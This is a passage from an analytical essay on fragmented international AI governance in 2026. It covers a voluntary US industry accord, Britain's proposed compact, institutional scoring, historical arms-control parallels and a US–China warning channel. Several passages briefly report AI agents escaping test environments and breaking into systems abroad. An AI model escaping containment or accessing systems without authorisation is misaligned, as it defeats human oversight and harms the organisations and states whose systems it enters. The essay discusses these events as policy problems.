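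Trump called the accord morally binding. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it contains no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no common testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits even if one auditor checked for far less than the other. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that lawmakers might later turn the measures into law.

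The latest proposal is Britain's "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced it in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek it. The G20 includes the United States and China, which are missing from the leaders' call. But it works by consensus, so either country could weaken the compact to terms it already accepts.

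### How divided the field is

In 2024, the UN counted seven countries that were in all seven initiatives it examined and 118 that were in none. Chesterman, the principal researcher for the UN body that made the count, identifies the seven countries as the members of the G7. Only two of them, Canada and Germany, were among the 20 countries at the launch of the leaders' call, so the newer group is not just an expansion of the older one.

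A wider 2025 survey by Geith and colleagues coded more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI. According to a summary by Guey and colleagues, the institutions have no clear hierarchy, many are concentrated in Europe, and they differ only weakly in what they do. This overlap makes duplicated work more likely, but it might also let one body take over if another failed. The survey ended before the newest bodies appeared, and it mapped the relationships between institutions rather than their values.

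Guey and colleagues tried to supply the missing part by coding 15 prominent instruments and institutions. They scored each for its emphasis on several themes (0, 0.5 or 1 for each) and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO's proposed design scores +2, the UN panel and dialogue 0, the Bletchley declaration −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. Western-led bodies tend to have negative scores and often admit only states that share certain values. China's WAICO proposal emphasizes development and opens membership to any state. Guey and colleagues find no established multilateral body that does both.

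The formula exaggerates the opposition somewhat. It has three positive themes and two negative ones, so a body that gave full emphasis to all five would score +1 and appear to favour sovereignty and development over rights and safety. A body that ignored all five would score 0, the same as one that balanced them. China's plan also lists "safety and controllability" among its principles. The scores are good evidence that the bodies emphasise different themes, but not that their rules conflict.

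The same data suggest that the bodies open to the most states are the least equipped to act. Guey and colleagues gave each case up to five points for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The four cases open to every state average 2.0 points, and the other eleven average 2.9. Only the AI Act has all five features. It binds the 27 EU members and lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models, so it is the strongest set of AI rules that several states share.

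International rules for AI still rarely conflict outright, mostly because few of them are binding, but differences in terminology could cause conflicts. Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. The White House used the new term for the dialogue with China, while the Chinese foreign ministry kept "AI". If the American definition covers only the most capable systems, the two governments might disagree about whether a break-in by a cheaper agent calls for a warning.

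Missing links between countries are a more immediate problem. The Australian government could not have relied on the US–China channel for a warning about the OpenAI agent, because Australia is not part of it. Connecting the United States, China and the 20 countries in the leaders' call directly to one another would take 231 separate lines, while connecting each of them to one common office would take 22. The leaders have asked for shared incident reports but have not said where to send them.

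### How AI compares with earlier technologies

The features that separated nuclear, chemical and biological technology give a mixed result for AI.

| Feature | AI | Closest earlier case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce input | Yes for training the largest models; much less for copying or running a finished one | Nuclear at first, biological later |
| Peaceful and military uses | Very hard to tell apart | Biological |
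| Secrets at risk from inspection | Serious: commercial, military and security secrets | Nuclear weapons sites |
| Separate hazards | Many, with strong effects on each other | Nuclear, with more hazards |
| Speed of change | Very fast | Faster than all three |

Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies make. Chesterman describes similar bottlenecks in cloud computing and model development, which a small number of firms in a few countries control. But anyone with the files of a finished model can easily copy them, whereas every nuclear bomb needs fresh uranium. Controlling chips therefore works only until someone publishes or steals the model. This favours early action by a small group of suppliers and gives them a reason to protect finished models as well as chips.

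The same general-purpose model can write a business report or help to choose a military target. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic disagreed publicly over military use of Claude, after Anthropic's chief executive asked that the military not use it for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Inspecting the model would not have revealed which uses the department intended. AI also has many civilian and military users, which makes it one of the technologies for which Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements, so rules about particular uses are more realistic than a ban. The best candidate may be a rule that only humans can decide to use nuclear weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres restated this rule in November, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. However, other states would find it very hard to check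 whether a government was obeying it.

Inspection can endanger security as well as trade secrets. Someone with full access to a model may be able to steal it, and a test for dangerous abilities can reveal weaknesses in other people's computers. According to Chesterman, the United States arranged government scrutiny of frontier models before their release in 2026, but the scheme was voluntary and its benchmarks were classified. A government that keeps its tests secret at home is unlikely to share them all with a rival. Outside evaluators can question a model without receiving a copy of it, which reveals less, as the sensor at the Soviet missile plant did. These tests could support a modest agreement, though a developer might show the evaluators a different version from the one it uses.

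AI's hazards include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control, autonomous weapons and mass disinformation. A single treaty on all of these would involve even more ministries than synthetic biology does. But access and safety, at least, affect each other directly. Spreading powerful models to poorer countries also spreads the ability to misuse them, and restricting models for safety can keep those countries out of the market. Under Johnson and Urpelainen's theory, two goals linked in this way should be negotiated together. In AI, the bodies that emphasise safety are largely separate from those that emphasise access, although the leaders' call does include both goals in one text.

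AI also changes faster than treaties do. EU officials proposed the AI Act in 2021, then had to rush to add rules on systems like ChatGPT before adopting it in 2024. A treaty that named particular techniques would probably go out of date too, unless it put them in lists that are easy to revise, like those for chemical weapons.

Rabitz's theory fits AI's early years fairly well, because governments have mostly adopted declarations and guidelines. But AI's abilities are changing so fast that governments can't count on agreement becoming easier if they wait.

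### What the incidents of 2026 could support

States adopted two treaties within five months of Chernobyl. They had a declaration, a planned communication channel and a proposed compact about five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and American companies had made voluntary promises. Chernobyl did far more harm, so the comparison does not show that AI diplomacy is unusually slow. But the features of the incidents help explain the kind of response they received.

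The break-ins crossed borders, as Chernobyl's fallout did, and the Australian case gave a foreign government a direct reason to object. But an intrusion into a database is less visible than contaminated fields, and outsiders may depend on the company to disclose it. The apparent cause was specific, since several of the agents had got out of test environments, and the remedies are specific too. The accord addresses unauthorised access, and the channel is for warnings. Like the first treaties after Chernobyl, these measures leave most other hazards unaddressed, including the use of a model to design a pathogen, which would not require the model to escape.

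No international body for AI had a position like the IAEA's in 1986. The UN panel could describe what had happened, but it had no authority to demand records or set a standard. Reporting a break-in to an affected country takes little effort, while a duty to delay releases until foreign evaluators are satisfied would fall most heavily on the companies and countries in the lead. A short agreement on notifying affected states therefore looks much more attainable than common limits on development. It would need a definition of "incident" based on the harm, and a contact office in every member state.

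Even this is less certain now than it was in 1986. The Soviet government, which was responsible for the Chernobyl accident, wanted an international agreement, whereas the United States wants a channel to China but has repeatedly opposed anything resembling global governance.

### The American case for national rules

On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Kratsios repeated the position in the Security Council the next day. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he supported international dialogue but wanted each country's own representatives to make its laws. In New Delhi he had argued that focusing on safety and speculative risks protects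 established companies, slows competition and keeps developing countries from participating fully in the AI economy.

Parts of this argument are strong. Large companies can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor, and a central body might keep bad rules in place for years, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp warned. American law can also bind all six companies in the accord at once, while a treaty would first need many states to agree. An act of Congress requiring independent audits, backed by penalties, could do more for safety abroad than a weak treaty with 150 members.

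But the administration chose voluntary promises instead of such a law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The concern about established companies applies to the accord too, since six of the largest will meet to develop standards for the industry. National law also leaves out the people of other countries. Australians can vote for Australian rules, but their parliament has little control over how an American company tests its agents, and American legislation would not bind Chinese developers.

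One can argue for accepting fragmentation without agreeing with Trump about AI's dangers. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who also co-wrote the framework convention proposal, makes a version of this argument in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). According to Chesterman's review, Maas argues that scattered institutions can experiment, learn from each other and reflect a world with several centres of power. He also accepts that small groups of like-minded states may have to settle norms first, even if this increases fragmentation. The UN panel could help these institutions learn by comparing their results, if companies and governments gave it their incident reports.

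### Layers or a single treaty

The Center on International Cooperation sees work at three scales: groups of like-minded states, the narrow arrangement between the United States and China, and the UN processes that include everyone. It suggests that these efforts might eventually converge at the UN. Guterres has proposed part of what that would require, including common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods of evaluating risks, and a framework for managing them under independent oversight. He has also endorsed the leaders' idea of a new institution (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026).

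Stubb personally favours a body like the IAEA within the UN, but told Politico that he wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject the body just because it belonged to the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the work. Leaving the choice of forum open may help attract the United States, but three forums could then each draft their own definition of a dangerous capability, unless one adopts another's.

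A layered arrangement suits AI's mix of features. The few suppliers of chips and frontier models could accept strict duties, while every state accepted a minimum, such as reporting incidents and criminalising certain uses. Nuclear export rules are divided in a similar way, but the nuclear suppliers had a shared list of goods and a firm condition of sale. The AI groups have neither, and Pax Silica gives its members no safety duties to build on.

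Other people want all states to agree to binding prohibitions. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that in September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of AI companies, urged governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. By early December 2026 governments had adopted no such agreement. Red lines could be narrower than a comprehensive treaty, since states would have to agree only on what nobody may do. States would still need to define each forbidden act precisely enough to recognise it, and to decide who may check for violations.

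The talks on autonomous weapons show how hard it can be to agree on international arrangements. States have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and a group of government experts has met since 2017. Its members have argued at length about the meaning of "lethal autonomous weapon" and "meaningful human control". Chesterman observes that governments able to deploy such weapons have generally been the least willing to accept even non-binding limits. In November 2026 Guterres was still asking states to begin negotiating a binding instrument. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms control treaty between the United States and China very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

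The framework convention that Villalobos and Maas propose would fall between the layers and the single treaty, and would start with a few firm duties. Based on the evidence from 2026, incident reporting is the most likely of these duties, because the leaders' call, the US–China channel and the Manchester Compact all include some form of it.

### Who has the power to build it

Maas's book examines AI governance from three angles: how AI changes society, how it disrupts law and institutions, and how overlapping institutions affect each other. He judges arrangements by whether they are effective, resilient and coherent. He offers a set of tools instead of a single plan, partly because the technology and people's goals for it may change. He is sceptical of banning AI techniques, since most of them also have harmless uses, and prefers to focus on what systems can do.

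Chesterman mainly objects that institutional design cannot be separated from power. Maas writes about what "we" should do, a word Chesterman found more than 400 times in the book, but the people able to do it have different interests. States can control markets and chips, but private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to bringing their digital laws into line with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect it.

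The events of autumn 2026 support much of this. Companies ran the tests from which the agents escaped, and under the accord they will also help to write the standards. Governments still have control, though. The chip controls show how much one state can do when it wants to, and American officials could make the accord compulsory if Congress agreed. Such power can also be withdrawn easily. In Chesterman's example, the United States extended its controls to some advanced models in January 2025, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule.

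Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, citing the two world wars and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which he says led to the IAEA. This claim is too strong, because the IAEA grew out of a proposal to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the Chicago Convention on civil aviation did not follow a disaster. Governments that take the claim literally may fail to prepare the draft agreements and contact offices that would let them respond quickly to a crisis.

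Power limits which designs countries can choose, but it does not determine their choice. In September 2026, the United States rejected a global regulator in a Wednesday speech to the Security Council, then agreed to a channel for warnings with China, its main rival, at a summit that ended on Friday. The distribution of power between the two countries had not changed in those two days. The channel required much less of the United States than a regulator would have, and it offered a way to find out whether an attack by a Chinese agent was deliberate.
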